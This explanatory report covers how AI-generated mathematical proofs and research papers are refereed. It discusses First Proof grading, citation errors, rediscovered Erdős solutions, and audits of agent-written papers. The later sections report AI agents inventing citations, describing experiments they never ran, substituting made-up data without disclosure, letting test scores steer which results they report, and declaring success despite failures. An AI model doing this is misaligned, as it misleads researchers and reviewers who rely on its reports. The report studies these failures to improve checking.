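The first batch, in February, had no funding and no formal grading. The organizers posted ten lemmas and gave companies and the public a week to try them. OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026) contained attempts at all ten. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, published their own solutions and discussed the best answers they got from public systems. According to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the models collectively solved at least six problems. But some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work people had done.

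For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Nature called this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Four systems produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Abouzaid and colleagues replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each solution to two or three referees, who gave the most weight to correctness. An editorial board then assigned each solution one of four grades.

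| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | There are a few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but repairing the proof takes significant effort | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two grades counted as a pass. To separate minor from major revisions, the organizers asked referees whether they would trust a mathematician from the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

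| System in June | Main model | Passed | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, returned only nine solutions because of a technical fault, and another fault corrupted Momus's runs.

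First Proof (2026) reports that in the October batch, ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil's two extra solutions therefore cost more than $900 each. Ten problems are too few to rank the two systems reliably. Nine successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, and seven with a rate from about 35% to 93%. A harness doesn't always help, since MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved only four problems.

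Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000 and solved no problems. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

### How far referees agree

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the referees' 100 individual recommendations from June. Referees of the same solution agreed on whether it should pass in 38 of 39 cases. The exception was the UCLA system's solution to problem 7, which was correct but so badly written that one referee asked for major revisions.

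They disagreed more often about the exact grade, in up to nine cases. The board's decisions were not entirely consistent either. ChatGPT's and Momus's solutions to problem 7 received the same set of recommendations, but the board rated ChatGPT's essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to Momus's.

With this much agreement, a second opinion is most useful on solutions that the first referee accepts. If one referee had read each of the 22 failed solutions and two had read each of the 17 that passed, June's grading would have taken 56 readings instead of 100. The saving might be smaller on a truly open problem. June's referees worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, and their reports compare the models' arguments with human solutions, which an open problem doesn't have.

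*Continual Graph Memory* also includes an example of grading that takes less work than expert review. Its own system, Ansatz, attempted the June and October problems outside the official tests. Its developers report ten passes on the June problems and nine full solutions on the October problems, but no referee read those proofs. For October, a model compared the system's conclusions with the published answers, which the paper distinguishes from reviewing a proof. Such a comparison is weak evidence that a proof is correct when the problem already states the conclusion, as four of the June problems did. For problem 4, ChatGPT invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and cited it as published. Its conclusion matched the expected one exactly, but all three referees rejected the proof.

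### What the reading costs

The thirty June referees met at Harvard for two days. That is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution and three and a half days per solution that passed. ChatGPT's solutions cost about $12 each to generate, so reading them almost certainly cost far more.

According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers of First Proof, called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task." First Proof shortened the refereeing by paying the referees and bringing them together.

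Some of the effort of reading these proofs comes from poor writing. One correct solution to problem 1 was so pedantic that referees lost track of the argument. Another included an overview of its strategy that a referee called "at best misleading", although the detailed proof was right. The UCLA solution to problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. None of the solutions to problems 2 and 7 included a figure, though mathematicians in those areas would expect one.

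Referees also found extensive borrowing without credit. Problem 2 is a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz recently published. All three systems that solved the problem adapted his argument, and two of them even reused the labels T, B, D and H from his paper without citing it. Under the rules, referees could not grade a correct solution below "minor revisions" for bad citations or exposition, so all three passed.

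First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that in October the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Separate scores are more useful than a single grade because exposition matters to an author preparing a paper but not to a reader who only needs to know whether a theorem is true.

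### Where the written proofs fail

Abouzaid and colleagues summarize the referees' reasons for each June decision. The 19 rejections fall roughly into four groups.

| Main reason for rejection | Solutions |
|---|---|
| The system said that its solution was incomplete | 5 |
| It proved something else or used an invented definition | 3 |
| It asserted the crucial step without a valid proof | 7 |
| It argued for a wrong answer or began from false inequalities | 4 |

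None of these summaries describes the failure as a slip in an otherwise sound calculation. The seven solutions in the third group are the most likely to mislead a reader, because they look complete.

Problem 8, for example, starts from a collection of objects with a symmetry that reverses their order, and asks whether the symmetry extends to a larger collection. The two mathematicians who contributed the problem wrote in advance that a solver has to do three things: realize that the answer is yes, construct the extended map, and verify that the map sends every object in the larger collection to another object in it. They gave an advanced system a 60–70% chance of managing the first two steps and a 40–50% chance on the third.

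ChatGPT's solution was clear on the easy material, but in place of the third step it had one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 also had a major gap, because it relied on a key fact that it wrongly claimed was in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but concluded that finishing one would take substantial work.

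A false premise that a proof presents as common knowledge can be harder to notice than a missing step. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe an example from a problem in the first batch about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory. The question is whether the measure is equivalent to a copy of itself shifted by a smooth function, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both.

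Gemini 2.5 Flash said yes. Its argument can be reduced to three links:

1. The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler distribution, the Gaussian free field.
2. The Gaussian free field is equivalent to its own shifted copy, by a well-known theorem.
3. The shifted free field is equivalent to the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure, because shifting both distributions preserves the first link.

The conclusion would follow if the first link held. Gemini called that link "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but it is false in three dimensions. The correct answer is no, because some event has probability 1 under one of the two measures and probability 0 under the other.

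Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight of Gemini's proofs, covering three problems. They did not confirm that any citation was invented, but in every proof they found at least one essential claim with no justification. They then tried to find such claims automatically, by searching for phrases such as "standard argument" and "clearly" and asking a model to judge each hit. This method flagged five claims, all of them real faults, but it found nothing in four of the proofs, where Gemini had applied a real theorem or formula whose conditions did not hold and had used none of the phrases. Eight proofs by an older, weaker model can't show how common these faults are in current systems.

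The June referees found a subtler case of the same kind in ChatGPT's solution to problem 5. The problem concerns a curve that moves at random and gets an extra push wherever its height is exactly zero. The question is whether the curve has at most one equilibrium, which here means a probability distribution over curves that does not change over time. ChatGPT's proof needed a property to hold for every starting curve, but the theorem it cited guarantees this only for almost every starting curve. The exceptions have probability zero under the known equilibrium, but a second equilibrium could give them all of its probability, so the theorem does not rule one out. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

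In another kind of faulty proof, every local step is correct but the pieces do not fit together. Any short piece of a Möbius band can be painted red on one side and blue on the other, but the colors cannot match all the way around. Someone who checked only short pieces would miss this. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report a similar gap in a solution to the eighth problem of the first batch, which concerns smoothing the corners of a surface. The model correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner using a change of coordinates, but it never checked that these changes were compatible where the regions overlapped.

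### Giving models a reason to stay silent

In June, admitting failure earned no more credit than giving a false proof. On problem 4, the board rejected both ProofCouncil's answer, which made some real progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the result, and ChatGPT's, which relied on a theorem ChatGPT had invented.

ChatGPT's prompt may have made matters worse. It told the model to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which left it no acceptable way to report failure. A better prompt would ask for a complete proof or, if the model can't find one, the strongest partial result and an exact description of what is missing.

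For October, First Proof introduced negative scores, so that a system would do better to submit nothing than to submit a wrong answer. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and no answer scores 0. If a system's proof has probability q of being correct, submitting it earns

q − c(1 − q)

points on average. This is positive only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, it always pays to submit. With c = 1 it pays only if the proof is more likely right than wrong, and with c = 9 only if the system is more than 90% sure. Someone with very little expert time should set a high penalty.

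October's scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. The last column of this table simplifies these scores to 1 for each correct solution and −1 for each incorrect one.

| System in October | Correct | Incorrect | Not submitted | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
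| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, was the only system to hold back answers. Two of the five solutions it submitted were still incorrect, but MerLean, which solved one more problem, would have given referees six incorrect proofs to read. At least one other system solved each of the five problems Siege skipped, so Siege may have held back some correct answers.

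A penalty helps only if the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. This rate may not apply to proofs. In the tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, never claimed to have proved a false statement. But it submitted three incorrect solutions in October, when the problems were sound and the difficulty was in proving them.

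### What experts add to a verdict

An expert who knows the literature can sometimes get more out of a solution than the model did. In Problem 3 in June, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight is included independently with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which the included weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

With three weights of 1/3, p = 0.4 fails. The total reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the weights are included, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, less than 0.4.

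ProofCouncil ruled out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that the inequality holds for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for 2/k appears to be new. The referees noticed that ProofCouncil's main tool was a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a question from the 1980s about sums of real numbers. ProofCouncil had not identified this link, although a known partial result on the conjecture settles every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The complete answer remains unknown, even to the mathematicians who contributed the problem, so ProofCouncil passed with a partial solution.

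Experts can also improve a proof that is already correct. In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model refuted standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve two problems. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, which researchers had assumed takes essentially n² steps. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network, which they had assumed takes essentially n³ steps.

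In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The gain has no practical value, since even for a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n². But many other results relied on the two assumptions, so researchers have good reason to want a proof they can follow and improve.

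Sometimes the experts have to decide what a proof must establish. In November a committee of five physicists and mathematicians assessed OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of another Clay problem. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed, and also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work.

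The committee had withheld the material while it checked the proof, and other researchers objected. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, because readers then get the result together with an account of what it establishes. But it decided that the physics community should set any such policy, and it released everything else it held, labeled as unassessed. Releasing material with such a label seems the better default for a widely watched problem, because other experts can start work immediately.

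### An order for reading

A referee who starts on page one may spend hours on routine material before reaching the gap. June's rejections suggest a faster order.

The referee should first read the final theorem, its definitions and any admission that something is missing, and compare these with the original problem before reading the argument. This would have been enough to reject about eight of the 19 solutions. In one of these, Momus made up a definition of "properly proximal", a term in problem 10, so its whole strategy was unrelated to the problem.

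The referee should check the hardest step next. Before opening the proof, the referee should write down where the known methods fail, as First Proof's contributors did. For problem 5, they noted that the push at height zero was too irregular for the classical methods, so a correct proof has to control that push somewhere. ProofCouncil's solution does this in Lemma 1, and all three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. At the same point, ChatGPT's proof had only the misquoted theorem. If the referee can't find where a proof overcomes the known difficulty, the proof is probably wrong. It may instead avoid the difficulty with a new method, in which case the author should have to explain how.

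After that, the referee should examine every claim that the proof calls standard, well known or clear. A text search finds the obvious ones, but it will miss a real theorem used in the wrong setting, so the referee should also compare the exact conditions and conclusion of each named theorem with how the proof uses it. The referee should pay particular attention to words such as "every" and "almost every".

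Quick tests can save time at any stage. Problem 4 compares the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes. Momus's solution began with two inequalities. A referee noticed that multiplying all the lengths by c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. Such an inequality cannot hold at every size, so both were false. In the problem's own inequalities, the two sides grow at the same rate.

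The remaining steps can be read last, but someone has to read them before accepting the proof. In the first batch, Litt found fatal mistakes deep inside tedious calculations, where the earlier checks could easily miss them. A referee who stops at a fatal gap should mark it and list the parts still unread. Otherwise the author may repair it and assume that the rest of the proof is correct.

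## Checking citations and whether the result is new

A scorer or a proof assistant can show that a result is correct, but not that it is new. A proof written in prose may also cite a paper for a difficult step instead of proving it. If the paper does not contain that step, the proof is incomplete.

### Four kinds of citation error

Dirac proved in 1952 that if every vertex in a graph with n ≥ 3 vertices has at least n/2 neighbors, the graph has a cycle that visits every vertex once. A proof that relies on Dirac's theorem can go wrong in four ways.

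| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The proof cites a paper that Dirac never wrote | Look up the paper |
| Real source without the claimed result | It cites Dirac's 1952 paper for a stronger theorem that Øystein Ore proved in 1960 | Find the statement in the paper |
| Real theorem used outside its conditions | It applies Dirac's theorem to two triangles that share a corner | Compare each condition with the case at hand |
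| Missing credit | It repeats Dirac's argument as if it were new | Search for the result and the method |

The two triangles share a corner, so they have five vertices in total. Four of these have only two neighbors, fewer than the 2.5 that the theorem requires. The conclusion is also false here, because a cycle through all five vertices would have to pass through the shared corner twice. A missing credit, by contrast, does not affect whether the mathematics is correct.

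Invented sources are the easiest of these errors to count. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave research-level problems to eight open-weight models without internet access and had a search agent look up every source the models mentioned in their reasoning. The agent judged 17.6% of 19,864 mentions to be fake, and 54% of the attempts contained at least one fake mention. Newer models cited far more sources than older ones, so they invented more per attempt. DeepSeek R1 mentioned about 5 sources per problem, while its successor V4-Pro mentioned 58, about 12 of them fake. Son and colleagues suspect that the newer models learned to cite while they had search tools and kept doing it without them, but they did not test this.

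A separate test on one small model used a prompt that called for a real attempt at the problem, with unresolved steps marked. The share of responses with an invented citation fell from 38% to 7%. The model also stopped answering with surveys of known results, which may explain part of the drop.

The other errors have no comparable counts. An and colleagues report that "a high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were faulty in some way when no separate agent checked them. They don't give the percentage or say how many of the faulty citations were to real papers that lacked the claimed result.

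The nearest figure for how often models use theorems outside their conditions comes from *Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 200 steps from published proofs where the author had cited an outside theorem, hid the citation, and asked models to find a source with a theorem that would justify the step. The best model succeeded 7.0% of the time. Models found real theorems much more often than that, but usually failed to show that the theorem fitted the step. The 93% failure rate does not measure how often finished proofs misuse theorems, because it includes cases where the model found nothing useful, and every model had to use the same limited search tool.

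Missing credit seems to be common even in correct work, as First Proof's referees found.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) tells an agent to look up every bibliography entry, confirm the exact title, authors, year and place of publication, and never cite from memory. This catches invented sources but not other errors. In the eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined, 16 of the 22 citations checked out, yet none of the proofs was correct.

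A wrong reference can also point to a real result. When Aletheia answered Erdős problem 1105, it made up publication details for a still-unpublished paper that did settle half of the problem. If a reference can't be confirmed, it is worth searching for the theorem itself before rejecting the proof. A referee checking a theorem's conditions should take the statement from the source rather than from the proof that cites it.

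### The October 2025 announcement

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems when he noticed that number 339 looked too easy to be open. He recalls in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math* that he put it into ChatGPT, which "just told me there was a reference". The problem came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, so a person might have taken a very long time to find the right one.

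Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem the site listed as open, and it found published solutions to ten. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke accurately described these problems as "listed as open". But Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post.

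The search was still valuable, because some of these papers were very hard to find. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Problem 515 is about integrals of a function along a path in the complex plane. A 1984 paper answers a more general question about subharmonic functions, without mentioning Erdős or the problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper. The comment depends on an earlier paper in German and isn't mentioned even in the standard published review of the 1961 paper.

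Finding such papers also saves people from working on solved problems. Either Sawhney or Sellke once presented problem 490 to fellow students as a beautiful open question, before finding that Endre Szemerédi had solved it in 1976.

GPT-5 sometimes exaggerated partial progress, but Bubeck and colleagues saw no case in which it claimed to have found a correct reference when it had not. Several of these researchers work for OpenAI, but anyone can check the ten papers. Son and colleagues did count invented sources, and the difference is probably due in large part to internet access, since GPT-5 could look papers up.

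### Three problems that already had answers

Erdős problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficient C(n), the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. It asks whether only finitely many products of different coefficients are equal to each other. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products. For every k from 3 up,

C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1).

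With k = 3, this gives C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). The small coefficients multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right. C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544, so the two sides are equal.

This is essentially the question from China's 2012 Olympiad selection test. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later answered it with the same family. Feng and colleagues note that someone on a contest-problem forum had called it "too easy". A search limited to research papers would probably have missed it.

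Problem 333 asks whether any sufficiently sparse set of whole numbers can be covered by the sums of pairs from a very small set B, one whose number of members up to N becomes negligible compared with √N as N grows. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully by itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was his second such mistake, and asked the site's members to put more effort into literature searches.

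The correction came quickly because the DeepMind team already knew the answer. Aletheia had cited the 1977 paper, by Erdős and Donald Newman, earlier that month. Someone who searched only for the wording of problem 333 could easily have missed the paper, because it appeared before Erdős asked the question and its theorem is about finite sets. Extending the theorem to infinite sets takes a standard method.

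Problem 1089 concerns g, the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances between them. Erdős asked whether g/dⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as d grows. For n = 2, g is d + 2, because d + 1 points can all be equally far apart but d + 2 cannot, so the ratio (d + 2)/d approaches 1.

Aletheia showed that the limit is 1/(n − 1)! for every n ≥ 2. For the upper bound on g, it cited a 1983 paper by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton. For the lower bound, it used as points all the lists of d + 1 zeros and ones with exactly n − 1 ones. These points lie in a d-dimensional space, there are at most n − 1 different distances between them, and their number grows like dⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!. The DeepMind team's experts eventually found the answer in a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős's question.

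### Reproducing a proof without credit

The 1981 paper never appears in Aletheia's logs for problem 1089, but its 1983 sequel appears many times. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely "subconscious plagiarism", their term for a model reproducing something from its training data without recognizing or naming the source.

The logs can't establish whether the model learned an argument from an existing paper during training. They record what the model searched for, opened and wrote during the run, so they can show that it copied from a paper it had opened. But training happened earlier and leaves no record of which documents an idea came from. The model may also have learned the argument indirectly, for example from lecture notes based on the paper.

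Bubeck and colleagues include a case that looks even more like reproduction. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes. It first defended a wrong answer with faulty arguments, one of which cited an online question and answer that did not exist. When challenged, it proved a lower bound. The two researchers then found a matching construction and thought they had a new theorem. But Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper.

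Dates are better evidence than logs that a model did not learn a solution in training. Epoch AI (2026) lists 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. By October 29, people or models had solved 17 of them, all after the latest known training cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested. Those models' training data cannot have included these solutions, though it might have included an older one that nobody has noticed. Direct copying is also less likely if a model's proof differs substantially from the published one.

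If someone has already proved a result, it is not new and the earlier author deserves the credit, whether the model reproduced the proof from its training data or worked it out again. The difference does matter for judging the model's ability. Feng and colleagues count working a proof out again as stronger evidence of ability than finding a paper, but they could not confirm that the model had done so in any of their cases.

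Unpublished work is even harder to check. Liu reports that after OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A literature search could not confirm or rule this out.

### What "open for decades" shows

Terence Tao warns against judging a problem's difficulty by its age. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he says that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have had no serious study. A problem may therefore have been open for 50 years without having resisted "all human efforts".

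By February 2026, AI tools had helped to change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, mostly through literature search, according to Scientific American. In August, Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved problems and 652 open ones on Bloom's site. A problem can be marked solved because of a new proof or the discovery of an old one, so the solved total alone is weak evidence of what models can prove.

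In January, Tao estimated that the AI tools of the time could solve only 1% to 2% of the open problems with minimal help. The 17 solutions on Epoch AI's list suggest that this figure is out of date, although the list is a selection and its count includes solutions found without AI. Tao's warning that a problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty still holds. Failed attempts by strong mathematicians are better evidence of difficulty, as is their opinion of the solution. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance result from May to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

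### How to search for an earlier solution

Researchers should search for earlier work once the statement is settled, and again when they have a proof, because the proof gives them new things to look for.

1. Restate the result in the vocabulary of neighboring fields. Problem 1089 is about distinct distances, but the papers that answer it are about "s-distance sets", which are sets of points with at most s different distances.
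2. Look for more general theorems and for finite or special versions. The answer to problem 515 was a special case of a broader theorem, and the answer to problem 333 extended a finite one.
3. Follow citations both ways, from the paper that posed the problem to later papers that cite it, and from the closest known result back to its sources. The title of the 1983 paper that Aletheia cited for problem 1089 ends in "II", and the answer was in the earlier paper by two of the same authors.
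4. Search outside journals and in other languages. Essentially the same result as Aletheia's answer to problem 659 was in a 2014 blog post. A partial proof of one First Proof problem was on an archived copy of a contributor's own website.
5. Ask a model in a fresh session to find sources for the finished theorem and its main idea. It should not have to defend the proof at the same time.
6. Ask a specialist, who may know of unpublished work or recognize the method.

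An easy solution calls for a longer search for earlier versions. In the study of 700 problems, nine of the 13 good answers were already in the literature. A search that finds 80% of such earlier solutions would catch about seven of the nine. About six answers would then look new, but about two of them would not be. Feng and colleagues find it highly plausible that people had also discovered all the AI solutions the team could not trace, but never published them because they seemed unimportant. An unpublished solution is much less likely for a famous problem, since anyone who solved it would have had good reason to announce it.

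A search that finds nothing is still worth recording. Bloom and Tao began to post such searches on the Erdős website, and Bubeck and colleagues call them a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. The record should list the wordings, the places searched and what remains unread. For problem 1089, an early entry might read:

> Our result is that g/dⁿ⁻¹ tends to 1/(n − 1)! for n ≥ 2. We searched two paper databases and one general search engine for "distinct distances" and "s-distance set". The closest result we found is an upper bound by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton (1983). We have not yet read the 1981 paper that theirs continues, and we have not asked any specialists.

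Anyone who read this entry would know to open the 1981 paper next.

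## When the result is an experiment or a data analysis

A reader who works through every step of a proof can tell whether the conclusion follows, but a paper about an experiment only describes its evidence, which consists of data files, programs and sometimes physical samples that most readers never see. Such a paper can be clear and consistent and cite its sources correctly even if nobody ran the experiment.

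Noise makes checking harder. Repeating an honest experiment usually gives a slightly different result, so a mismatch does not prove that the first result was wrong. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one in 20 tests of a treatment with no effect will give a significant result by chance. Language models are also trained on many papers, so the numbers they invent tend to look like real ones.

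### Do agents' papers match their work?

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. This gave 15 open problems that needed only computation, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, with the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. GPT-6 Astra then graded the 135 papers against conditions that the scientists had reviewed and the agents had seen in advance.

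No submission met all the conditions, and 114 failed the part on whether a paper truthfully reports the work behind it. Many had several faults.

| Fault | Submissions (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper describes work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
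| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of an existing method | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

The grading was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a submission. Some of the mismatches were small. In one, the agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 epochs, but according to the logs it had trained for 320. In another, it claimed to have used ten random seeds but had used nine.

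GPT-6 Astra passed this part on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which could have helped it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12, compared with six under the official grading, but it also found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers. The pass rate therefore depends on the grader, but OpenAI's lead probably doesn't come only from having an OpenAI model do the grading.

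### Placeholder data and failed runs

Programmers often use made-up data to test whether a program runs. This is harmless if they switch to the real data before reporting a result. An agent may omit this step by mistake, or may treat the made-up data as good enough.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed an experiment that could detect this. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a study and write the paper. The task was to train a program to sort sequences of colored shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule. The researchers invented the task, so neither system could have seen the answers in its training data. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set.

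With 30% of the labels flipped, even a program that has learned the rule perfectly gets 30% of the test marked wrong, so a legitimate score cannot be much above 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in another. In these runs it had used a subset of the data or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither. In one of the two, it scored only 66% on data it had made up, so the substitution could not be detected from the score. The reason recorded in the logs for the substitution was faster training or prototyping.

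A failed run also leaves a gap in the results table, and agents sometimes fill it with invented results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared 117 agent-written computer science papers with the files behind them. They found results or settings that did not match the files in 77% of the papers by Kimi Code, 31% of those by Claude Code and 5% of those by Codex. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. Claude Code did so occasionally, when an experiment had failed. Codex's low rate was partly due to caution. It often presented its work as a small pilot study, and 41% of its papers had too few experiments to support much of a conclusion. Newer models have since replaced the ones these three agents ran on.

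*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports similar problems in four attempts to have a chain of six agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the method. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra saw agents drift away from the planned method when it became hard to carry out, and declare success despite obvious failures, but four attempts are too few to show how common these problems are.

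An agent can also report missing work as complete because of an ordinary mistake. In one run that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but left the four runs at one setting out of the program that launched the experiments. It then wrote a checker that took its list of runs from the same program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent trusted the checker in later reviews. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the four missing runs.

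### Leaks, lucky runs and convenient metrics

A result can mislead even if every number in it is real. One cause is leakage, in which test data get into the training data. Suppose a program is right on 70% of new cases but has memorized every case it trained on. If 30% of the test cases were also in the training data, it will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%.

Luo and colleagues found no case of either system training on the test data, but both systems let test scores influence which of their studies they reported. Researchers normally choose between versions of a method using separate validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. To detect the influence of test scores, Luo and colleagues ranked finished studies in sets of five by their training and validation results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the study with the best training and validation results had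 the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same study.

| System | Test scores | Chose the study with the best validation results | Chose the study with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

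Each row is based on 200 choices. Choosing the study with the best test score exaggerates the result because that score is partly due to luck. If a method scores 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs, the best of 20 runs can be expected to score about 71.9. Someone who reports only that run will seem to have improved the method by almost two points, even though the method hasn't changed.

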